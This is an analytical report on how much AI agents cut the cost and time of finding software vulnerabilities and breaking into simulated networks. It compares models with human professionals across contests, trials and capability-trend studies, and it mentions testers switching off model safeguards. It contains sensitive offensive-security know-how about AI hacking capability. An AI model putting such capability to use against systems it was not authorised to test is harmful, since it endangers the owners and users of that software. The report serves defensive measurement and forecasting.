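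Stronger models seem to need less of this help. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models the engineered prompt plus a map of how the program's functions call one another. Compared with the bare prompt, the two together raised the findings of Gemma-4-31B, a small model, from 13 to 25.5 per run but didn't change GPT-5.5's total. According to PentesterLab's August 2026 newsletter, the security company Winfunc found six flaws in the web server NGINX with GLM models and is now removing parts of its harness because newer models do more of the reasoning themselves.

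A harness also can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task. A small version of Qwen 3.5 could not run Provos's workflow at all. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, solved under 4 percent of the difficult tasks in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026).

A better model can find many more flaws without making each one much cheaper to find. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, GLM-5.1 found 71.5 flaws per run, and GLM-5.3 found 121 with the same harness and engineered prompt. The share of false reports fell from 28 to 15 percent, but the model cost per flaw fell only from $0.99 to $0.87. Spending more doesn't guarantee better results. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 on its highest setting cost 5.7 times as much as Opus 4.6 on a medium setting and scored lower, though only on small code samples.

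### Two readings of the curl scan

Mythos Preview's scan of curl produced one Low-severity vulnerability and, by Epoch AI's count, four false positives. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The timing of other reports supports this view. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a flood of good AI reports replaced the poor ones around March, before Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview.

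The other reading is that there were few flaws left for even a perfect tool to find. Earlier AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes. In Epoch AI's interpretation, which combines the two readings, earlier models were already good enough to find nearly everything that Mythos would have found.

Some flaws did remain, since curl's maintainers confirmed five more vulnerabilities from the later scan's 45 reports. But Stenberg calls the findings trivial in severity and says the project may reconsider taking part if this continues. Curl may have few serious flaws left, even though minor ones keep turning up.

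One finding is too few to choose between these interpretations. Even if scans like this one found five vulnerabilities on average, about one in 25 would find no more than one. A better test would give Mythos and an older model equal budgets to search a version of curl from before the AI-prompted fixes. Those fixes would provide a list of flaws to find, though a model might have seen some of them in training.

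### Average and marginal cost

The average cost of a finding is total spending divided by the number of findings. The marginal cost is the extra spending needed to get one more. The two differ because the easiest flaws tend to turn up first.

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each model twice on the same code, so we can estimate both the average and the marginal cost per flaw. A GLM-5.3 run cost about $105 and found 121 flaws on average, or $0.87 per flaw. The two runs together found 160 different flaws, so the second added about 39, at $2.70 each. Each additional flaw cost about three times as much as the average flaw in a single run, although the model, harness and code were the same.

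This can be written as a general rule. If an average run finds a share r of everything that two runs find together, and both runs cost the same, then

cost per new flaw in the second run / cost per flaw in the first run = r / (1 − r)

Across the 24 configurations that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, r ranged from 68 to 91 percent, so a second run cost about 2 to 10 times as much per new flaw.

If an old tool had made the first GLM-5.3 run and an equally good new tool had made the second, the new tool would appear to be three times as expensive. The opposite error occurs when a company tries a new tool on neglected code. The tool appears inexpensive because the code has a backlog of old flaws, which lowers the first scan's average cost per flaw. The next scan has to search the same amount of code for fewer flaws.

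Revelio's results show how much the cost of finding a vulnerability can depend on the software being tested. With the same models and settings, Revelio spent about $6 per vulnerability in libheif, an image library, and $51 in DNSMasq, a network program, though both had been fuzzed for years. Comparing an old tool on DNSMasq with a new one on libheif could therefore show a ninefold cost reduction even if the tools were equally good. Revelio found only five flaws in libheif and one in DNSMasq, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

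Changing models can also lower the marginal cost, because different models miss different flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests found 265 flaws. No configuration found more than 60.4 percent in its two runs, and 14.3 percent were found by only one configuration. AISLE says it found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it. Cloudflare recommends regularly swapping the models in a scanning system for this reason. A new model may therefore find flaws that an older one missed even if it is no better overall, and the older model might do the same if it went second.

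### What a fixed-budget comparison would have to show

A fair comparison of two models would run both on the same version of the same program, without access to each other's findings. Each would get the same budget, which would cover failed runs and checking the reports. With a cheaper model, that budget could pay for more runs or a more thorough harness.

Including the cost of checking reports can change which model is cheaper. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 flaws per run at $0.11 each, and GPT-5.5 found 86.5 at $1.25 each, so one GPT-5.5 run cost as much as about nine Luna runs. But 10.6 percent of Luna's reports were false or unresolved, compared with 6.5 percent of GPT-5.5's. If a person spent an hour checking each report at $150 an hour, the total cost per confirmed flaw would be $168 for Luna and $162 for GPT-5.5.

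Both models would also need to run in more than one harness, because a single harness might suit one model better. Each model would need several runs, because Galea Curmi and Wilde saw the number of findings from the same set-up vary by as much as a third. The people confirming the flaws and rating their severity shouldn't know which model found them.

The comparison would show that the new model had made discovery cheaper only if that model found more distinct vulnerabilities of the same severity than the old one for the same total cost, by a margin larger than the variation between runs. But the ratio of findings would not be the reduction factor. In the invented fuzzing example, ten times as much machine time raised the expected number of flaws only from 1.7 to 2.7. If machine time became ten times cheaper, a fixed budget would therefore find only 1.6 times as many flaws, even though finding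 the original 1.7 would cost a tenth as much. Testing both models at several budgets would show what the same result costs with each, and the ratio of those costs is the reduction factor.

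## How do AI tools compare with people when both are timed and costed?

Comparing models with one another shows which is cheaper, but measuring how much they save over a person requires giving people and AI systems the same task and recording the time and money each spends. Few tests have done this, and even fewer were run by organisers with nothing to sell. The largest independent test, the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, had no human contestants. Its results are too old to show what AI can do now, but its design is still one of the best.

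### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave each of seven teams $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits. The teams' systems then spent about 143 hours searching for flaws and repairing them without human help.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the contest's records and code. The scored tasks used 24 open-source programs of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines and contained 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities, so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Eight of the 48 scored tasks had no planted flaw.

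A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and three times as many for a patch. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced the score. One team, Theori, lost 16.3 points to these penalties, which moved it from second place to third.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) in the final and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each competition task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws beyond the planted ones.

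Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 is the cost of one "task success", not of finding one vulnerability. A task success could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on another tool's report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on models. That is about $6,650 for each of the 54 planted flaws, or 44 times the $152 figure. Including the 18 real flaws lowers the cost to about $5,000 per flaw.

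Those averages overstate what a single buyer would pay, because seven teams searched the same programs and the money also paid for patches. The winner, Team Atlanta, earned 79.6 points for triggering inputs. Each input earned at most two points, so at least 40 must have scored. Even if the team had spent its whole $135,000 budget, the average cost would have been at most $3,375 per scoring input. None of these figures includes the cost of the teams' engineering work during the two-year competition.

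The 54 discoveries also can't all be credited to AI. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer, a type of tool that predates AI agents, on the same tasks. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in programs written in C. It used 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost $445 at a hypothetical five cents an hour, or $13 per flaw. The fuzzer's task was easier, however, because the researchers ran it only on entry points that led to a flaw.

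The contest's main weakness here is that no people searched the same programs. DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the $152 is the cost of a scoring success of any kind, while a bounty is the price paid for a vulnerability.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026. If DARPA paid out the full amount, it spent about $16,900 per flaw, though this is again the price DARPA paid, rather than what the work cost the teams.

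### Professionals and agents on the same network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a Stanford-led team (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search a live university network of about 8,000 machines for vulnerabilities. The researchers weren't neutral, because they built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, but they have released it as open source.

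Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each and scored the first ten hours. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The version of ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings. It cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional's wage of $60. Lin and colleagues also report that some versions cost $18 an hour, but the $18 version was the one with GPT-5, which came seventh.

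The table divides the cost of ten hours by the number of valid findings.

| Searcher | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 9 of 11 | $590 | $66 |
| Average professional, at $60 an hour | 6.9 of 7.1 | $600 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the $2,000 fee | 6.9 of 7.1 | $2,000 | $290 |

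The reduction factor for the cheaper version is 2.9 measured against wages and 9.6 against the fee. For the better version, it is 1.3 against wages and 4.4 against the fee. The two most productive professionals each found 13 valid flaws, at $46 per finding based on the hourly wage, so they were cheaper per finding than the AI system that came second.

Even the saving over wages mostly disappears once we include the cost of checking reports. If someone on the same $60 wage spends an hour checking each report, valid or not, the cost per valid finding is $140 for ARTEMIS with GPT-5, $139 for ARTEMIS with mixed models and $149 for the average professional. One of the false reports claimed a successful login when the server had sent the agent back to the login page. The cost figures also leave out the time of a research team member who watched the agents throughout.

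The speed comparison depends just as much on what counts as a finding. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, stopped on its own in under 20 minutes with four valid findings, at least 17 times the average professional's hourly rate. But the simpler agents mostly reported what a network scanner would show, and Codex's total score was well below those of most professionals.

People and agents also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS missed this flaw because it had trouble with the graphical interface. But it found a flaw in an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers would not load the page.

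The study was small, and the university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Penetration tests also usually last one or two weeks. Many of the findings were weak passwords, outdated software or poor settings, so the costs may not apply to finding new flaws in source code.

### What happens when people get AI help

Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI is the best way to measure how much AI speeds them up. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of them access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked on three chains of tasks, which included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

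Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, which slowed some of them down.

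Another weakness of the speed-ups is that they include only people who finished. Suppose two people finish a task without AI in two and four hours, an average of three. With AI, they would take one hour and two, but a third person who would otherwise have failed now finishes in six. The average is still three hours, although AI halved the time for the first two. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who finish in each group may not be comparable.

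A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with simple instructions and no human participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants in the earlier study had been given eight hours and had mostly failed the harder challenges.

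The contrast is striking, but we can't calculate a reduction factor from it because we don't know how long the people who failed would have needed, and an expert might have been much faster. The AI runs also weren't fully autonomous or independent, since someone had to step in when a process hung, and one model used progress that another had left on the target system.

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box, provides a larger comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams. About 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams.

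*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) puts the AI teams' advantage at up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* puts the advantage in solve rate at 3.2 times overall and 1.7 times among the top 5 percent. The two accounts seem to disagree about whether the advantage is larger among elite teams, but they probably use different measures. Channel Insider also reports that the elite AI teams were 312 percent faster, or 4.1 times as fast, so the best teams gained more in speed than in the share of challenges they could solve.

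NeuroGrid teams chose whether to use AI rather than being randomly assigned, and those willing to set up agents may have been more skilled or more committed. Contest times also exclude preparation. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that, in two earlier contests, one AI team spent about 500 hours building its system and another spent 17 hours improving prompts. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, that preparation would have cost about $75,000 for the first team and $2,550 for the second.

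### The $1.73 puzzle

The largest reduction factor reported by a public body comes from a single task. AISI tests models on 95 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the solver must exploit a security weakness to obtain hidden text. One task required building a tool to decode a compiled program. AISI reported, as quoted by Slashdot, that GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, with no human help, for $1.73 in model fees.

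A human expert would need about 12 hours to solve the puzzle, according to Digital Today. The 20 hours given in some accounts is the estimate in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* for The Last Ones, a separate exercise in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. The longest task in AISI's set of puzzles takes 12 hours, so this one can't take 20.

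The implied reduction factors are:

Time: 720 minutes / 10.4 minutes = 69
Cost at $60 an hour: $720 / $1.73 = 416
Cost at $150 an hour: $1,800 / $1.73 = 1,040

The human times are uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks.

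The $1.73 also covers only one successful run. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the model's average success rate on the hardest group of tasks as 71.4 percent. If that rate applied to this puzzle, there would be two failures for every five successes. If each failure cost as much as the success, the cost per success would rise to $2.42. But AISI lets a model use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on tasks like these. If each failure used all 50 million, at a hypothetical $1 per million, the cost per success would be about $22, and the factor of 1,040 would fall to 83.

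One small test published its costs with failed runs included. *花1500美元让AI“黑”自家App*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the security researcher Kasra Rahjerdi built an app with a hidden flaw and gave each model up to two hours and $10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 succeeded in seven of ten runs, at $6.62 per run and $9.46 per success. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded only three times but cost $0.62 per success. About half of the $1,500 Rahjerdi spent went on failed runs and runs left out of the results.

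A puzzle also differs from a real search because the solver knows that there is something to find and recognises it immediately. If the agent spent $1.73 on each of 100 programs, only one of which contained a flaw, the search would cost $173. If it found the flaw but also raised ten false alarms, checking the 11 reports for an hour each at $150 an hour would add $1,650, for a total of $1,823.

A person who spent 12 hours on every program would cost $180,000, so the reduction factor would be 99 instead of 1,040. But experienced people often give up early on unpromising software. If the person spent two hours on each of the 99 programs without a flaw and 12 hours on the one with a flaw, the cost would be $31,500 and the factor would be 17. These numbers are invented, but they show how a factor above 1,000 on a puzzle could be much smaller in an open-ended search.

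There is some direct evidence that broader searches cost more. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents did well on nine separate web puzzles. When the company pointed them at the whole site that hosted the puzzles, they no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between parts of the site without following up promising leads. That search was still easier than most real ones, because the site was full of planted flaws. SC Media reports that when the researchers tried an agent on a real incident, it had not found the cause after an hour and about 500 actions.

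AISI's latest test, Zero Energy, partly addresses the objection that someone has planted the answer. It simulates the well-protected network of a company that does sensitive research, and its designers left no deliberate way in. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) calls it the most difficult network exercise the institute has built. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

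All 12 attempts succeeded, so failures can't add much to the cost, although the other 11 runs may have cost more than the fastest. The five hours aren't comparable with the five months that experts spent building the network, because building a network is a different job from breaking into it. Taking over a network also differs from finding new flaws in source code.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

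AI tools can also help beginners find vulnerabilities. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter for the news site CyberScoop describes finding a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations, and could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An outside security service validated the report within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number.

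Otto had no coding experience and didn't know some of the basic terms at first. He used the two models to learn them and to get suggestions for where to look. He did know the security industry, and used that knowledge to choose important software that thousands of experts hadn't already searched. One suggestion, from the model Gemini, was to look at WordPress plugins that handle files.

This is good evidence that someone who can't program can find a real vulnerability, but not of how often a beginner would succeed. Even if Otto was a typical beginner, one success in one attempt is statistically consistent with a success rate as low as 2.5 percent. At that rate, a finding would take 240 hours on average. The true rate may well be much higher, but a reporter who found nothing would have been less likely to publish the story.

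We also can't calculate a reduction factor, because Otto didn't try the same search without AI. Hiring a beginner may not be the cheapest way to use the models. At a hypothetical $30 an hour, six hours of work would cost $180. The automated search of WordPress plugins described earlier cost roughly $107 to $182 per vulnerability, including checking and development.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) timed another novice, who used an AI tool, against human solvers on several contest puzzles. The novice was about average on two. On another, the novice took seven hours, compared with a human average of 1.8, partly because the tool couldn't operate a debugger properly and the novice had to do some of the work by hand.

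Expertise seems to matter more on harder targets. When Bajaj and colleagues tried to exploit their Linux flaw, the agent tried for two days to get past one of the kernel's protections and failed, and then a human expert found a way around it. The flaw had already been discovered by then, but people may need similar expertise to prove that a difficult flaw is serious.

### Why the results differ so much

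The tests described here used different targets and baselines, and they didn't all count failures.

| Test | Target | Human baseline | Treatment of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Mostly planted flaws in real programs | None | Total spending includes failed work, and errors cost points |
| ARTEMIS | Live network | Ten professionals | Counts invalid reports but not the cost of checking them |
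| RAND trial | Set challenges | Randomly assigned group without AI | Completion rates include failures, but speed-ups don't |
| NeuroGrid | Contest puzzles | 958 teams that chose not to use agents | Solve rates include failures |
| GPT-5.5 puzzle | One puzzle | About 12 hours for an expert | Leaves out failed runs |
| CyberScoop | Real plugin | None | One successful attempt |

The AI Cyber Challenge has the best accounting, because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted and could count how many each system missed. ARTEMIS has the most realistic comparison with professionals, but nobody knows how many flaws the network contained. The RAND trial has the best control group, but its participants weren't experts.

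A test's realism also depends on whether its flaws were planted. *SoK*, a review led by the US standards agency NIST (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), classes results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence and bases its conclusions on real software. Its autonomy scale measures how much of a task a person still has to do, but doesn't count checking the results afterwards. A system can therefore be rated fully autonomous even if that checking accounts for most of the cost.

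The reduction factors range from 1.3 for the better version of ARTEMIS, measured against wages, to 1,040 for the GPT-5.5 puzzle. This gap may reflect differences in the models as well as in how realistic the tasks were. ARTEMIS used models from 2025, and RAND's repeat of its own challenges shows how much better agents had become by the following spring. Running a current model on a network like the one in the ARTEMIS study, again alongside professionals, would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the choice of task.

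## How fast are the measured abilities and costs changing?

A reduction factor measured with last year's model can be badly out of date. Most published trends track ability, which is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. There is less direct evidence on cost, and the most detailed comes from smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain.

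### How researchers estimate a time horizon

Researchers first time experts on a set of tasks, or ask experts how long each task would take. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate at each length. One simple curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here p is the model's success rate, t is the time an expert needs for the task, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 60 minutes and k is 1. The model then solves 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 50 percent horizon is an hour and its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes, so two studies of the same model can report different horizons if they use different success thresholds.

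AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's set and to attempts of at most 2.5 million tokens.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

H(m) = H_0 × 2^(m / D)

H_0 is the starting horizon, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12 / D) each year.

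Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, used this method on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50 percent horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. That is about 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every ten months, close to the 9.8 months that Lyptus got by fitting a curve to all the models it tested.

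### Doubling times

The table converts the published doubling times into yearly factors. The last row is for comparison and shows AISI's calculation from the software engineering horizons of METR, a research organisation.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
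| Lyptus, for models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, for models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, for models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI's older estimate implies that horizons become 8 times as long over two years, and its newer one implies 34 times. The newer estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since its doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

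Both Lyptus and METR found slower growth when they included older models. METR (2026) puts the doubling time for software tasks at around 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Of the 15 models that Lyptus tested, listed in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out before 2024, so its longer trend depends heavily on those three. Lyptus's trend since 2024 is a better guide to current tools, but it may still be too slow, since the two strongest models in the study lie above it.

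The next models beat the trend by much more. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Claude Mythos Preview, released a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time for this work, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump. AISI says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

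No published doubling time seems to include models released since June 2026. The best evidence on them comes from Zero Energy, the simulated company network described in the previous section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do as well.

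This is a large advance, but it can't be turned into a doubling time. Calculating one would require knowing how long an expert needs to break into the network, and having enough tasks of different lengths to show where each model starts to fail.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

AISI's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, six successes out of six are consistent with a true success rate as low as 54 percent, so we can't conclude that a model is 80 percent reliable at this length. We also can't tell how quickly its success would fall on longer tasks, because AISI has none longer than 12 hours.

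The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on few of these long tasks. Similarly, METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 software tasks of eight hours or more.

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend only if they vary with task length. If experts overestimated the time for every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If horizons appear to grow from one hour to eight in 15 months, the apparent doubling time is 5 months. But if the eight-hour tasks really take four hours and the one-hour estimates are right, the true doubling time is 7.5 months.

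The estimated horizon also depends on which experts are timed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimated a horizon from a hacking contest in which 8,129 human teams registered, using the times of the top 1 percent. Typical teams would have taken longer, so using their times would have given a longer horizon for the same AI results.

An earlier study of hacking tasks shows how large such effects can be. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) relied mainly on contest records of how long the first team took to solve each puzzle. It found a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025 and estimated a doubling time of about 5 months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Lyptus's estimate for that model was about ten times as long.

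Progress may have sped up between the two studies, but much of the tenfold gap between their horizons probably comes from their different tasks and estimates of how long people take. Peters gave each model only one attempt per task and used AI to help estimate the human times. The studies' doubling times, 5 and 5.7 months, are much closer than their horizons, which is some reason to trust the growth rate more than the horizon lengths.

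### The effect of token limits

An agent that runs out of tokens counts as failing, even if it would have succeeded with more. Lyptus normally allowed two million tokens per task. Raising the limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase that large would normally take about ten months.

AISI found a similar effect in its own tasks. About 8 percent of them required budgets of at least ten million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million. The newest models kept improving with budgets beyond 100 million. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular concluded that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

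AISI nevertheless keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates horizons. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon. The limit also makes models easier to compare over time, but it probably understates progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

At the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, reading 2.5 million tokens costs $12.50. An expert who spent 12 hours on AISI's longest task would cost $1,800 at a hypothetical $150 an hour. A company that wanted the task done would have little reason to stop the model after spending $12.50, less than 1 percent of the expert's cost.

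Giving two models the same token limit helps when studying costs, because the better one can't get ahead just by using far more tokens. The surge in findings that followed Project Glasswing is harder to interpret because it could reflect greater token use. But equal token limits are equal budgets only if the models cost the same per token.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Combining many tests reduces dependence on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend would have reached around November, about 7 months later (90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (interval of 1 to 5 months).

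These figures depend on which version of a model the testers had. An early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing's partners received was much stronger. Some early comparisons therefore understated the difference between the two models.

The index mostly measures exploit building. ExploitBench, one of its components, gives the model a description of a known flaw in Chrome's V8 component and scores how much control the model can gain with it. A model could do very well on this test without being able to find new flaws. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which also starts from known flaws.

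Epoch AI found no public benchmark still hard enough to separate the best models at discovering flaws in source code. Mythos Preview may be well ahead of the earlier trend in discovery too, but the seven-month figure is not evidence of that. The index also doesn't include what each score cost to achieve.

### From ability to cost

A model with a three-hour horizon doesn't necessarily take three hours. The three hours refer to the expert, and the model could finish in ten minutes or take two days. It could also cost less than a dollar or more than the expert. Calculating a cost requires three more numbers:

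cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / success rate

Suppose an older model uses 4 million tokens per attempt at an average of $1 per million and succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, so each success costs $20. A newer model uses 8 million tokens at $2 per million and succeeds in 80 percent of attempts. It is four times as reliable and would have a much longer time horizon, but each success still costs $20. In a real search, checking reports would add to this cost.

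Cost can also fall when measured ability stays the same. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve the Zero Energy exercise, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. The newer model was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less. Both models solved the exercise in every completed run, so a test that recorded only success would have shown no improvement.

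The median of $168 is a better estimate of GPT-6.2 Astra's cost than the $50 for its fastest run. Both figures are for breaking into a network, not for finding new flaws in source code.

Some researchers have started to measure cost as well as success. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents on both, using three runs of each of 39 hacking puzzles. It counts the agents' tools as free, which is reasonable for simple commands on one machine but would leave out a large expense in a search that also used thousands of hours of fuzzing.

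### The cost of attacking smart contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues came closest to measuring a cost trend directly, in a late 2025 research project with Anthropic. They collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent received a contract's source code and had up to an hour to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. The researchers then ran the exploit on a simulated copy of the blockchain and checked whether the agent had gained at least a minimum amount of money.

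One study compared four generations of Claude models by the number of tokens they used in successful attempts. Its main text gives a 70.2 percent fall in the median over about six months, but a chart caption gives a 65.8 percent fall from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. The caption also gives an average fall of 22 percent per generation, which implies a smaller total fall.

| Reported fall in tokens per successful exploit | Reduction factor over six months | Reduction factor if the pace held for a year |
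|---|---|---|
| 70.2% | 3.4 | 11 |
| 65.8% | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 22% in each of three steps | 2.1 | 4.4 |

Xiao and colleagues estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four, which is accurate enough for comparing similar models. The figures exclude changes in the price per token. If that price had also halved, a 3.4-fold reduction in tokens would have meant a 6.7-fold reduction in cost.

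A bigger problem is that the trend covers only successful attempts, while most of the cost of a search comes from attempts that find nothing. In the same study, researchers ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two new vulnerabilities, an average of $1,738 each.

If the two successful runs cost the average amount, cutting their tokens by 70 percent would have saved only $1.71 of the $3,476. To lower the cost per flaw much further, a new model would also have to stop sooner on contracts without flaws or find flaws that the old one missed. If it found four flaws for the same money, the cost per flaw would halve. Better selection of contracts would also help. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall for all these reasons.

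The $1,738 cost per flaw is very uncertain because it comes from only two findings. The 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of findings runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the cost per flaw between about $480 and $14,000. The scan also took place only once, in October 2025. Without a scan of similar contracts by an older or newer model, we can't tell how quickly the cost of finding a new flaw is changing.

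Xiao and colleagues also found that the simulated money the best models could steal had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. That rate would be equivalent to about a 600-fold increase a year, but it depends mostly on how much money the vulnerable contracts held. Two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the value, so learning to exploit just one of them would greatly increase the amount a model could steal.

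The number of tokens agents need has probably fallen for other software too, though perhaps not by the same amount, since most searches involve reading code, testing ideas and recovering from errors. Smart contracts are usually much smaller than a browser or an operating system, and their source code was available for every test. An agent that has to search millions of lines may spend most of its tokens finding the right place to look, and this study doesn't measure improvement at that.

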